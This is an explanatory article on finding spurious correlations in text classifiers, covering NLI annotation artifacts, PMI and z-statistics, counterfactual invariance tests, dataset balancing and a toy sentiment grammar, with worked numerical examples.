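# Finding spurious correlations with training-data statistics and with counterfactual tests

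## What a spurious correlation is, and two ways to look for one

A spurious correlation is an association between a property of the inputs and the correct answer that holds in a model's training data but that the task gives no reason to rely on. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) imagine a medical research centre that builds a program to detect a diagnosis from the text of patient records. The records come from several hospitals, some of which see the condition more often than others. Each hospital also writes its records differently, perhaps with its own boilerplate at the top, so the boilerplate predicts the diagnosis. A program that relies on it will do well on records from these hospitals and worse on records from a new one.

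Such a program is a classifier, a model that outputs one of a fixed set of categories. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses spam detection as an example. The input is an email, and the label, which is the right answer for that email, is "spam" or "not spam". The model learns from a set of labelled examples called its training set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs move closer to the labels. This procedure doesn't distinguish a property that makes an email spam from one that happens to accompany spam, because using either brings the outputs closer to the labels.

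Many text classifiers are trained in two stages. A language model is first trained on a large body of general text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Stanford HAI's *What is Fine-Tuning?* gives the example of adapting a general model to medical terminology or legal documents. Experiments on spurious correlations often start with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A fine-tuned model can keep patterns from its earlier training as well as learn new ones.

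A cue is a property of the input, such as a word, a background, a length or a block of boilerplate, that may correlate with the label without being part of the task. Calling a property a cue leaves open whether this correlation exists and whether any model uses the property.

For Feder and colleagues, a correlation is spurious if some factor carries information about both the text and the label in the training data, as the hospital does, and if that factor's link with the label could fail elsewhere. A link that only varies in strength doesn't qualify. "Boring" might count for more against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the reviewer's verdict in both cases. Deciding what counts as part of the task takes some judgement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, leave it to the analyst to decide whether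 a film's genre is a reasonable basis for predicting a reviewer's sentiment.

### Natural language inference

Several of the best-studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI). The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if neither holds. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, explain that the task is attractive because the only hard problem a system must solve is working out what the sentences mean. A cue that gives away the label removes this advantage, because a model can then score well without comparing the two meanings.

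*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, worked on it. Each worker saw a photo's caption, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example using the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

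| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

People wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, so the three labels are almost equally common, and a word with no link to the label should appear with each of them about a third of the time. But the writers knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis, so any habit they had when writing false sentences entered the data under the label "contradiction". A spurious correlation that comes from the way people collected or wrote a dataset is called an artifact.

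Checking the labels doesn't remove artifacts. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but a careful annotator will still label a contradiction correctly when it contains a telltale word.

Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MNLI, because photo captions describe only simple, visible scenes. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training set, so the test data have a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five. Workers wrote the hypotheses much as before, one for each label. The mismatched half tests whether a model works on unfamiliar kinds of text. It is a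 weaker test for artifacts, because workers did the same writing task for both halves and could have brought the same habits to both.

### Two questions about one cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples with the word as for examples without it. They add that this figure alone doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on "never". Counting examples in a dataset can show whether a cue goes with a label, but not whether a trained model uses the cue.

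For example, suppose that half of 1,000 emails are spam and the cue is a horizontal line above the signature.

| | Spam | Not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Line present | 400 | 100 |
| Line absent | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 emails with the line, 400 are spam, so P(spam given line) is 0.8, against 0.5 for the emails as a whole. The odds of spam are 400 to 100 with the line and 100 to 400 without it, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 0.25, or 16, which is a strong association by any ordinary standard.

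Two filters trained on these emails could learn different rules. The content filter goes by what the email is about and gets all 1,000 right. The line filter outputs "spam" whenever the line is present and "not spam" otherwise. A dataset statistic is any quantity computed from the examples and labels alone, so its value is the same for both filters. A larger sample or a better significance test would not change this.

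Accuracy is a poor substitute. The line filter is right on 800 of the 1,000 emails, which distinguishes it from a perfect content filter but not from a mediocre one that also got 800 right.

Editing the emails does distinguish the filters. If we delete only the line from the 500 emails that have it and run both filters again, the content filter gives the same 500 answers, while the line filter changes all 500 from "spam" to "not spam". This is a counterfactual test, and each email together with its edited version is a counterfactual pair. Feder and colleagues call this kind an invariance test, because the right answer stays the same and the prediction should too. They pair it with the sensitivity test, which makes a minimal edit that does change the right answer. If we rewrite the 400 spam emails that have the line as ordinary correspondence but keep the line, the content filter changes its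 answer on all 400, and the line filter changes none of its answers.

Some of the confusion on this subject comes from the vocabulary. For Veitch and colleagues a spurious correlation is, informally, a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. For Ravuru and Srivastava it is a pairing of a label and an attribute in the training data. The same phrase thus names a fact about models in one paper and a fact about data in another. It is easier to think clearly with "correlation" kept for the data and "reliance" for the model, where reliance is the degree to which the output depends on the cue with other things held fixed. Either can be present without the other:

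| | Model relies on the cue | Model does not rely on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the training data | Counting and editing both turn up the cue (the line filter) | Counting turns up the cue, but editing it changes no predictions (the content filter) |
| No correlation in the training data | Counting turns up nothing, but editing the cue changes predictions | Neither method turns up anything |

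The top right cell should contain many cues, since Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with its labels. The bottom left looks odder. Suppose the line appeared in 250 spam emails and 250 others, for an odds ratio of exactly 1. A filter could still treat it as a sign of spam if it had learned to do so before fine-tuning and the 1,000 balanced emails failed to change that. Mistakes in this cell are more worrying because the model is still biased even though a check of the dataset finds no problem. A cue in the top right mostly leads to an unnecessary repair.

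Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table. A model might change its answer on 60 of the 500 emails. And "no correlation" always means that someone found none in the data they examined, using the statistic they chose.

### What a test can change

Deleting the line changes the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for explaining a model's behaviour by whether they examine the input, the model's internal components or its training data.

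Changes to the input usually take the least work. In an early method for images, researchers cover one patch after another with a grey square and record how the prediction changes. The model stays the same, so any difference in output comes from the change in input.

Changing a model's internal state is useful when a cue is hard to cut out of a text. Researchers can alter individual neurons or whole layers while the model runs, or remove a concept such as gender from the numbers the model uses to represent a sentence. But these interventions can be imprecise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) examined several common ones and found side effects. For example, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions.

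Intervening on the training data means adding, removing or reassigning the cue in that data and then training a new model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an example with restaurant reviews. The experimenters kept only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, which left 4,038 training examples in which the cue and the label always agree. The model learned to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appears. The 4,279 test cases were positive reviews that don't mention ambiance and negative reviews that do.

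Retraining a model and editing an input test slightly different things. Retraining shows what a training procedure does with a correlation of a given strength, which is good evidence about where reliance comes from. One would still have to test an older model, trained on the unfiltered reviews, to find out whether it used "ambiance".

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Ravfogel and colleagues observe that research on language models often uses causal terms loosely, especially "counterfactual". The terms come from a three-level causal hierarchy proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, association, covers what we can learn about one thing from seeing another, and includes all dataset statistics. The second level, intervention, covers what would happen across a population if someone set a variable to a chosen value. The third level, counterfactuals, covers what would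 have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

Evidence from a lower level generally isn't enough to answer questions at a higher one. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives an example for each step. Sales data can show that people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but not what customers would do if the price doubled. A controlled experiment can measure a drug's effect on a group, but nobody can re-run it on the treated patients to see how they would have done without the drug.

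Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the top two levels with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. The interventional effect of saying heads rather than tails is zero, since neither call is better on average. The counterfactual effect is $10,000, because tails would have won on this flip.

The same thing can happen with a classifier. Suppose a third spam filter treats the line as a sign of spam in short emails and of legitimate mail in long ones, and does the reverse when the line is missing. Given the 500 emails with the line, half of them short, it labels the 250 short ones as spam. If the line is deleted from all of them, it labels the 250 long ones as spam instead. Deleting the line changes every prediction but leaves the overall spam rate the same.

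Veitch and colleagues have a condition that this filter fails. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been with the cue set to z and all else fixed, and f for the model. The model is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. A weaker condition asks only that the distribution of outputs over the whole population be the same whichever value someone imposes on the cue. The third filter meets the weaker condition on these 500 emails and violates the stronger one on all of them. An average over counterfactual pairs can hide the same kind of cancellation, so it is worth looking at how many individual predictions moved and in which direction.

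In medicine the stronger condition can't be checked directly, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. It is easier to check in a model. As Feder and colleagues point out, the causal system under study is then the predictor itself, and an experimenter can run it on both versions of an input without changing its weights. Models that write text need one more precaution, because they normally pick each word partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an edit. Ravfogel and colleagues infer random draws that fit the original text and reuse them after the change. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input doesn't need this step.

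The harder part is usually producing X(z), the edited input. Deleting a horizontal line is easy, but Feder and colleagues ask how to turn a book review into a restaurant review, or an American text into a British one, while keeping everything else constant. "Colors" should become "colours", but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". They also warn that someone who rewrites an NLI example to remove its negation may accidentally add a new cue. If the prediction then changes, either the missing negation or the new wording may be the reason.

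## Counting words in SNLI

The workers who wrote SNLI's false captions had to describe something that couldn't be true of a photo they hadn't seen. They could quickly contradict a caption about almost any activity by writing that the person is sleeping. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for habits like this by counting how often each word appears in hypotheses with each label. "Sleeping" was one of the clearest signs of contradiction, along with "nobody", "no" and "cat". The researchers suspect that "cat" signals contradiction because so many of the original photos show dogs.

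Entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably used in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral ones add details that the caption doesn't settle, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or give a reason for what someone is doing. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their example about two dogs, the entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", contains two typical entailment words, and the neutral one gives the dogs a purpose, "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

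Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different shortcuts. Together, these shortcuts let a classifier that is given only the hypothesis do far better than chance.

### Pointwise mutual information

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

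PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ] = log [ P(label given word) / P(label) ]

A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about that label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports counts for two-word phrases in SNLI. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. About a third of all examples are contradictions, so the PMI is log(1 / 0.333), or 1.10 with natural logarithms, the highest value possible with three equally common labels.

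A phrase that occurs only once, in a contradiction, also scores 1.10. To fix this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing the PMI. The one-off phrase then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI falls below 0.01, while "nobody is" still scores about 1.00. This works well enough, but there is no theoretical reason to add 100 rather than 10 or 1,000.

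PMI can also be used to compare groups of writers. *IndoNLI* (2021), which introduced an Indonesian NLI dataset, reports generally lower PMI values for hypotheses written by experts than by lay writers. The three words most strongly associated with contradiction were all negations in the lay data, compared with only one of the top three in the expert data.

### The argument that no word should predict the label

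Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that neither "nobody" in SNLI nor "amazing" in a film review should predict the label on its own if the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. They include "amazing" even though it is real evidence that the reviewer liked the film, while "nobody" looks like an accident of how people wrote SNLI. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't decide from that word alone. The meaning comes from how the words combine, so a model that scores well by adding up individual words has learned about people's writing habits rather than how to understand language.

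"Competency Problems" calls a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, P(label given word) is 0.5 for every word, and with the three labels in NLI it is one third. The paper acknowledges that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort real reviews. Other researchers object that some word correlations are part of the task.

The competency assumption is a choice about what to count as spurious, so no experiment could confirm it. It is useful because it gives every word the same expected frequency, which lets an analyst test a whole vocabulary without first deciding which words are legitimate evidence.

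### How biased writing changes the counts

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source and throws some of them back. Suppose there are two labels, and half of the examples containing "amazing" are positive. The writer keeps all of these but rejects a share r of the negative examples containing the word, drawing a replacement each time. For every positive example that survives, 1 − r negative ones do, so

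P(positive given "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This frequency is 0.5 if r is 0, two thirds if r is 0.5, and 1 if the writer rejects every negative example with the word. Even a mild bias makes a difference, since rejecting 18% of these examples raises the frequency to 0.55. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of the data that biased writers produce, and don't believe that people write this way.

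The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so more data from the same writers will not bring the frequency back to 0.5. What changes is the amount of random variation. With n occurrences of the word, the observed frequency has variance

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n),

which is the usual p(1 − p)/n with p = 1/(2 − r). (Gardner and colleagues print the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, which must be a slip. At r = 0 it would give 1/(16n), whereas the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n).) As n grows, the observed frequency settles ever more tightly around the biased value. A large dataset therefore has more detectable artifacts than a small one that the same people wrote in the same way.

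Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because one person's bias towards a word can offset another's bias against it. This doesn't work for habits they share. If the instructions lead everyone to write "animals outdoors", hiring a thousand more writers will produce more sentences with that phrase without reducing the bias.

### The z-statistic and the Bonferroni correction

To decide whether a word's frequency is further from the expected one than chance would explain, Gardner and colleagues use the z-statistic:

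z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed frequency of the label among the word's n occurrences, and p₀ is the frequency expected without bias. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. With two labels and an observed frequency of 0.55, the result depends heavily on n:

| Occurrences of the word | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
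| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 10.0 |

Chance alone often produces a z of 1.0. A z of 3.2 would be persuasive for one word picked in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words. If none of them had any link with the label, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would still flag about 280. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For SNLI, the permitted rate becomes 0.01/28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million, which requires a z of about 5. In the table, only the word with 10,000 occurrences passes. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the same correction when comparing many features of two text samples to check whether someone has modified a language model.

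In SNLI, where p₀ is one third, a word with 100 occurrences must appear with one label about 57% of the time to pass. The threshold falls to 41% with 1,000 occurrences and 36% with 10,000.

The correction is strict, but the test can still be too lenient because it treats a word's occurrences as independent when they aren't. Many of SNLI's writers produced hundreds of pairs, so one person's favorite phrase can appear many times. Gardner and colleagues also count a word twice if it appears twice in one example. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, and a word that only just passes the test deserves some suspicion.

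*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) uses a less strict correction to find words associated with high or low scores when language models rate research articles. It runs a chi-squared test, another standard test of association, on every word and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged words that are false positives. Even this procedure misses some real associations, partly because synonyms spread the evidence for one topic across several words.

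### Words that a PMI cut-off misses

With three equally common labels, a short formula connects the two statistics:

z = √(n/2) × (e^PMI − 1)

PMI measures how strongly each occurrence indicates the label, while z also grows with the square root of the number of occurrences. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) uses a closely related formula to choose which symbols a tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for a model, should merge. There, too, the formula is meant to keep very rare pairs from dominating the ranking.

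Román Jaimes's counts show how far the two statistics can diverge. The last row is a made-up phrase that occurs once.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 60 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 33 |
| man is | 56,721 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 13 |
| (one-off phrase) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.4 |

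A PMI cut-off of 0.5 keeps the one-off phrase and drops "in the" and "man is". A z cut-off of 5 does the opposite. Gardner and colleagues found the same pattern with single words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z-statistics for neutral, while "there" ranks first and "near" fifth for entailment. These common words appear only slightly more often with one label, so a list of the highest PMI values leaves them out.

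The order changes among the obvious words too. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) give "sleeping" a z of 92.9 for contradiction and "nobody" only 68.4 in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. "Nobody" is the more reliable sign, since 99% of the examples with it are contradictions according to *No More Distractions* (2024), but "sleeping" has the higher z because it is much more common.

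It isn't obvious that "in the" belongs on the list. Román Jaimes regards it as noise. He first ranked phrases by local mutual information, which multiplies the PMI by the number of times the phrase and label occur together, and "in the" came top for contradiction. When he replaced that number with its logarithm, "nobody is" came first, and every phrase in the top 15 went with contradiction at least 83% of the time. Gardner and colleagues would object to this change because it removes the weak but well-supported correlations that their test was meant to catch. Ranking by the logarithm suits an analyst who has time to repair only 20 phrases, but checking whether the dataset is free of word cues requires looking at the weaker correlations too.

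Weak correlations between words and labels can also become strong when a language model writes the hypotheses instead of people. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to several language models and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. In the human-written portion of SNLI used for comparison, "to" and "for" each occurred with the neutral label less than 80% of the time. In GPT-4's version, "to" did so 85% of the time and "for" 89%, with thousands of occurrences each. "Swimming" appears more than 16,000 times in GPT-4's version, 92% of them with the contradiction label. This gives a z above 150, compared with less than 50 for "sleeping" in the human-written portion. Reading individual pairs would have revealed few faults, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with GPT-4's intended label on 94% of the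 pairs they checked.

### Whether models use the weaker words

To find out whether models respond to such words, Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after fine-tuning on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, from those that occur at least 20 times. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities it assigned to the label.

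The high-z words raised the average probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a similar test on RTE, an older NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset, which is plausible, but they also used a different model (RoBERTa) for RTE, which may also have contributed.

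This is a kind of counterfactual test, since it swaps one word for another in an otherwise empty input. It shows that the fine-tuned model has a leaning for these words in isolation. Gardner and colleagues warn that single-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence. A leaning of 8 or 15 points could easily disappear when the model has a real premise and hypothesis to compare.

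The averages also don't isolate the weaker biases. The 50 words with the highest z for contradiction almost certainly include "sleeping", "nobody" and "no", which also have a high PMI. If a dozen such words moved the model by 50 points each and the other 38 had no effect, the average would be 12 points. To show that models use words like "for" and "near", one would have to separately test words with a high z but a low PMI, preferably by replacing them in full sentences.

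Their other evidence comes from filtered data. Earlier work had identified the "ambiguous" part of SNLI, the examples on which a model's confidence fluctuates during training, and found that models trained on it generalise better. Gardner and colleagues recomputed the word statistics on these examples and on a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer significant words, including fewer of the common ones with a low PMI. This fits the idea that weak correlations do harm, but ambiguous examples probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as being harder. The comparison also didn't test how a model responds when a word is changed.

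Other designs come closer to testing whether a model relies on particular words. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) deletes words from full inputs and measures how much this reduces the information the model can use to predict the label. For SNLI, the words whose removal causes the largest reductions include many from Gururangan and colleagues' list. This is better evidence of reliance, although mostly for the strong words. Deletion also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a word the model needs, because deleting "sleeping" removes part of the hypothesis's meaning. *No More Distractions* keeps the sentences intact and compares accuracy on test examples where a biased word appears with its usual label and examples where it appears with another label. A model that relies on the word should do worse on the unusual examples, but those may also be harder for other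 reasons.

A strong dataset statistic can point to a cue that is missing from a model's input. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examines ten collections of scientific text used to test programs that detect AI writing. A simple classifier that uses only surface features, not content, matches or beats the winners of the corresponding competitions. In some collections, the main cue is whitespace left over from how people collected the human-written documents. A detector cannot use this cue if its tokenizer discards extra spaces.

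### Removing and balancing the words

Changing the training data is another way to test whether the statistics matter. Wu and colleagues built a filter that goes through a dataset in batches and rejects any example with one of the features most biased towards its label. The features include words, word pairs, length, the overlap between the two sentences, and the prediction of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. Filtering SNLI this way left 127,000 of its 549,000 examples.

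A BERT model trained on the remaining examples scored 84.9% on the ordinary test set, down from 90.5%. On a harder set of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, it scored 80.5%, compared with 80.3% before. It is mildly encouraging that accuracy on the hard set didn't fall after three quarters of the training data was removed. When Wu and colleagues added filtered examples from a text generator to bring the total back to 549,000, accuracy rose to 82.4% on the hard set and was 87.6% on the ordinary one. The original model had probably relied on something that the filter removed, but the filter used so many features that the gain can't be attributed to words specifically. Some word correlations also survived. In a larger dataset of 928,000 examples built the same way, the most strongly correlated words still had z-statistics of about 17.

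Deleting examples can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then be a sign that the label is not contradiction. They suggest balancing the words across labels instead.

One way to remove this kind of bias is to edit examples, and Gardner and colleagues calculated how often an edit should change the label. Suppose a word goes with the positive label 55% of the time, and editors rewrite the examples but leave that word in. If every edit reverses the label, the frequency in the edited set is 45%, so the bias only changes direction. If half of the edits reverse it, the frequency is 50%. The calculation assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they admit is unrealistic for language. Still, it fits two datasets they examined. In a set of yes/no questions, editors had changed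 the label a little under half the time for the typical word, and almost no words were still significantly associated with a label. In a set of film reviews, editors had changed the label every time, and the edited reviews showed about as much word bias as the originals.

Román Jaimes gets the same balance by keeping the originals next to the edited versions. He had a language model edit the premise so that the label changes but the hypothesis, including its telltale phrase, stays the same. After further training on these pairs mixed with ordinary examples, a small model got both halves of a test pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 88.4%, about a point lower than before. The test pairs came from the same editing procedure, so part of the gain may come from practice with that kind of edit. The balance is also incomplete. In the originals, "nobody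 is" occurs only in contradictions, and the procedure turns contradictions into entailments. The phrase therefore appears equally often with those two labels in these pairs but never with neutral, so a model can still use it to rule out neutral.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) leaves the dataset unchanged but gives less weight in training to examples whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. The trained model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. This drop is modest, and agreement is only an indirect sign of reliance on hypothesis-only cues, because two models also agree when both are right. Balancing the data is also limited as a cure. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) finds that a model trained on balanced data may still represent the cue internally,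 especially if the cue helps determine the label in combination with other words.

Even if every single word were perfectly balanced across labels, cues of several words would remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four short reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every PMI and every z-statistic is zero. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Finding such cues requires searching for patterns longer than one word, as Ravuru and Srivastava do with small executable rules.

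Balancing pairs too would solve that problem, but it would also make the task impossible, because only the pairs carry information about the label in these four reviews. If the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves no information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. They also doubt that all simple correlations should be removed. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who has to guess how someone felt about a gift is right to use that correlation.

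## A toy grammar that separates correlation from causal irrelevance

Schwartz and Stanovsky's gift example suggests that some correlations between words and labels belong to the task. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) presents a miniature language in which one can work out exactly which correlations belong. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was not too greasy", and the label is its sentiment. By design, the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective, not on the subject.

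A probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each, generates the sentences. The top rule picks a dish and a sentiment together:

| Dish | Sentiment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | positive | (1 + α)/4 |
| sushi | negative | (1 + α)/4 |
| pizza | negative | (1 − α)/4 |
| sushi | positive | (1 − α)/4 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and sets how strongly pizza goes with praise. At zero there is no link.

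Two more rules turn the sentiment into words. A positive sentence uses "was delicious" with probability β₊ and otherwise "wasn't greasy". A negative sentence uses "was greasy" with probability β₋ and otherwise "wasn't delicious". Eisenstein's grammar allows many phrasings of each kind, but two verbs and two adjectives are enough for the arithmetic.

### Three ways for a word to correlate with the label

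The dish correlates with the sentiment whenever α isn't zero. Half of all sentences are about pizza, so

P(positive given "pizza") = [(1 + α)/4] / (1/2) = (1 + α)/2,

which is 0.8 if α is 0.6.

"Wasn't" correlates with the sentiment if writers negate more often in one kind of review than in the other:

P(positive given "wasn't") = (1 − β₊) / [(1 − β₊) + (1 − β₋)].

This is 0.5 only if β₊ equals β₋. For the adjective,

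P(positive given "delicious") = β₊ / [β₊ + (1 − β₋)],

which is 0.5 only if β₊ equals 1 − β₋. People would have to write "wasn't delicious" about bad food as often as they write "was delicious" about good food.

| β₊ | β₋ | P(positive given "wasn't") | P(positive given "delicious") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

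Only the last row removes both correlations, and people don't write reviews that way. Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations to biased or primed writers, an explanation Eisenstein considers too narrow. The second row assumes only that writers prefer to say things directly, which isn't bias in any ordinary sense. A larger grammar adds more conditions that must hold to remove every correlation, so a realistic dataset in which no word correlates with the label would be extremely rare.

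### Two definitions of a harmless word

Under one definition, a word is harmless if it carries no information about the label, so P(label given word) equals P(label). This is essentially the competency assumption, and Eisenstein calls such words uninformative features. Under the other definition, a word is harmless if changing it would not change the true label. Eisenstein uses "counterfactual invariance" for this too, although here the term describes the true label rather than a model's prediction.

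Neither definition implies the other. Take 1,000 sentences with α at 0.6 and both β₊ and β₋ at 0.8:

| Word | Sentences with the word | Positive among them | Odds ratio | Does swapping the word change the right label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 500 | 400 | 16 | never |
| delicious | 500 | 400 | 16 | always |
| wasn't | 200 | 100 | 1 | always |

"Pizza" and "delicious" have the same counts, so they have the same PMI and z-statistic (13.4), and no statistic based on one word and the label can distinguish them. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" always reverses it. No test based on such statistics flags "wasn't" as an artifact, and it also reverses the sentiment.

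Counting whole sentences would reveal the difference in this language, which has only eight. "The sushi was delicious" is always positive, just like "the pizza was delicious", so the dish gives no further information about sentiment once the rest of the sentence is known. In real reviews, though, almost every sentence is unique, so an analyst has to decide which differences between sentences to ignore, and that requires some idea of what makes a review positive. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness must rely on such domain knowledge.

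The causal definition is attractive because it helps predict which correlations will last. Frequencies tend to change from one collection of text to another, while word meanings mostly stay the same. If the next group of reviewers dislikes pizza and α becomes −0.6, the accuracy of a model that answers "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi falls from 80% to 20%.

The same reasoning also supports Gardner and colleagues on one point. A model that uses only the adjective is also right on 80% of these sentences, but the rate of negation can change from one dataset to another, like any other frequency. If writers elsewhere negate half the time, the model's accuracy drops to 50%. A model that relies only on "delicious" is therefore fragile, even though the word affects the label.

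### Necessary words and sufficient words

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He use two probabilities to separate these kinds of dependence. Each describes what would happen to the correct label if someone changed a feature but kept the context the same.

- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place.
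- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the positive label. Negation in NLI can be necessary without being sufficient. If a premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and you can't determine the label without knowing whether "not" is there. But adding "not" often doesn't create a contradiction. "The man is famous" and "The man is not famous" are both neutral if the premise says only that a man is playing a guitar.

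Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. By this definition, both the director's name and "not" are spurious, but a good model should ignore only the name. The definition works less well in the toy grammar, where adding "wasn't" to any sentence with "was" reverses the label. The word is therefore fully sufficient for both positive and negative sentiment, so its spuriousness is zero even though it doesn't reliably indicate either label.

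To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature with something that fitted the context, and labelled the results by hand. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and zero for punctuation. They used only 20 examples, too few to distinguish 0.8 from 0.7 but enough to distinguish either from zero.

Balancing affects the two kinds of feature differently. If a cue is irrelevant, making it independent of the label restores the data to how they would have looked without the accidental link, so training on the balanced data does not push a model to treat examples with the cue differently. If a cue is necessary, labeling examples with it requires different knowledge from labeling examples without it, even after balancing.

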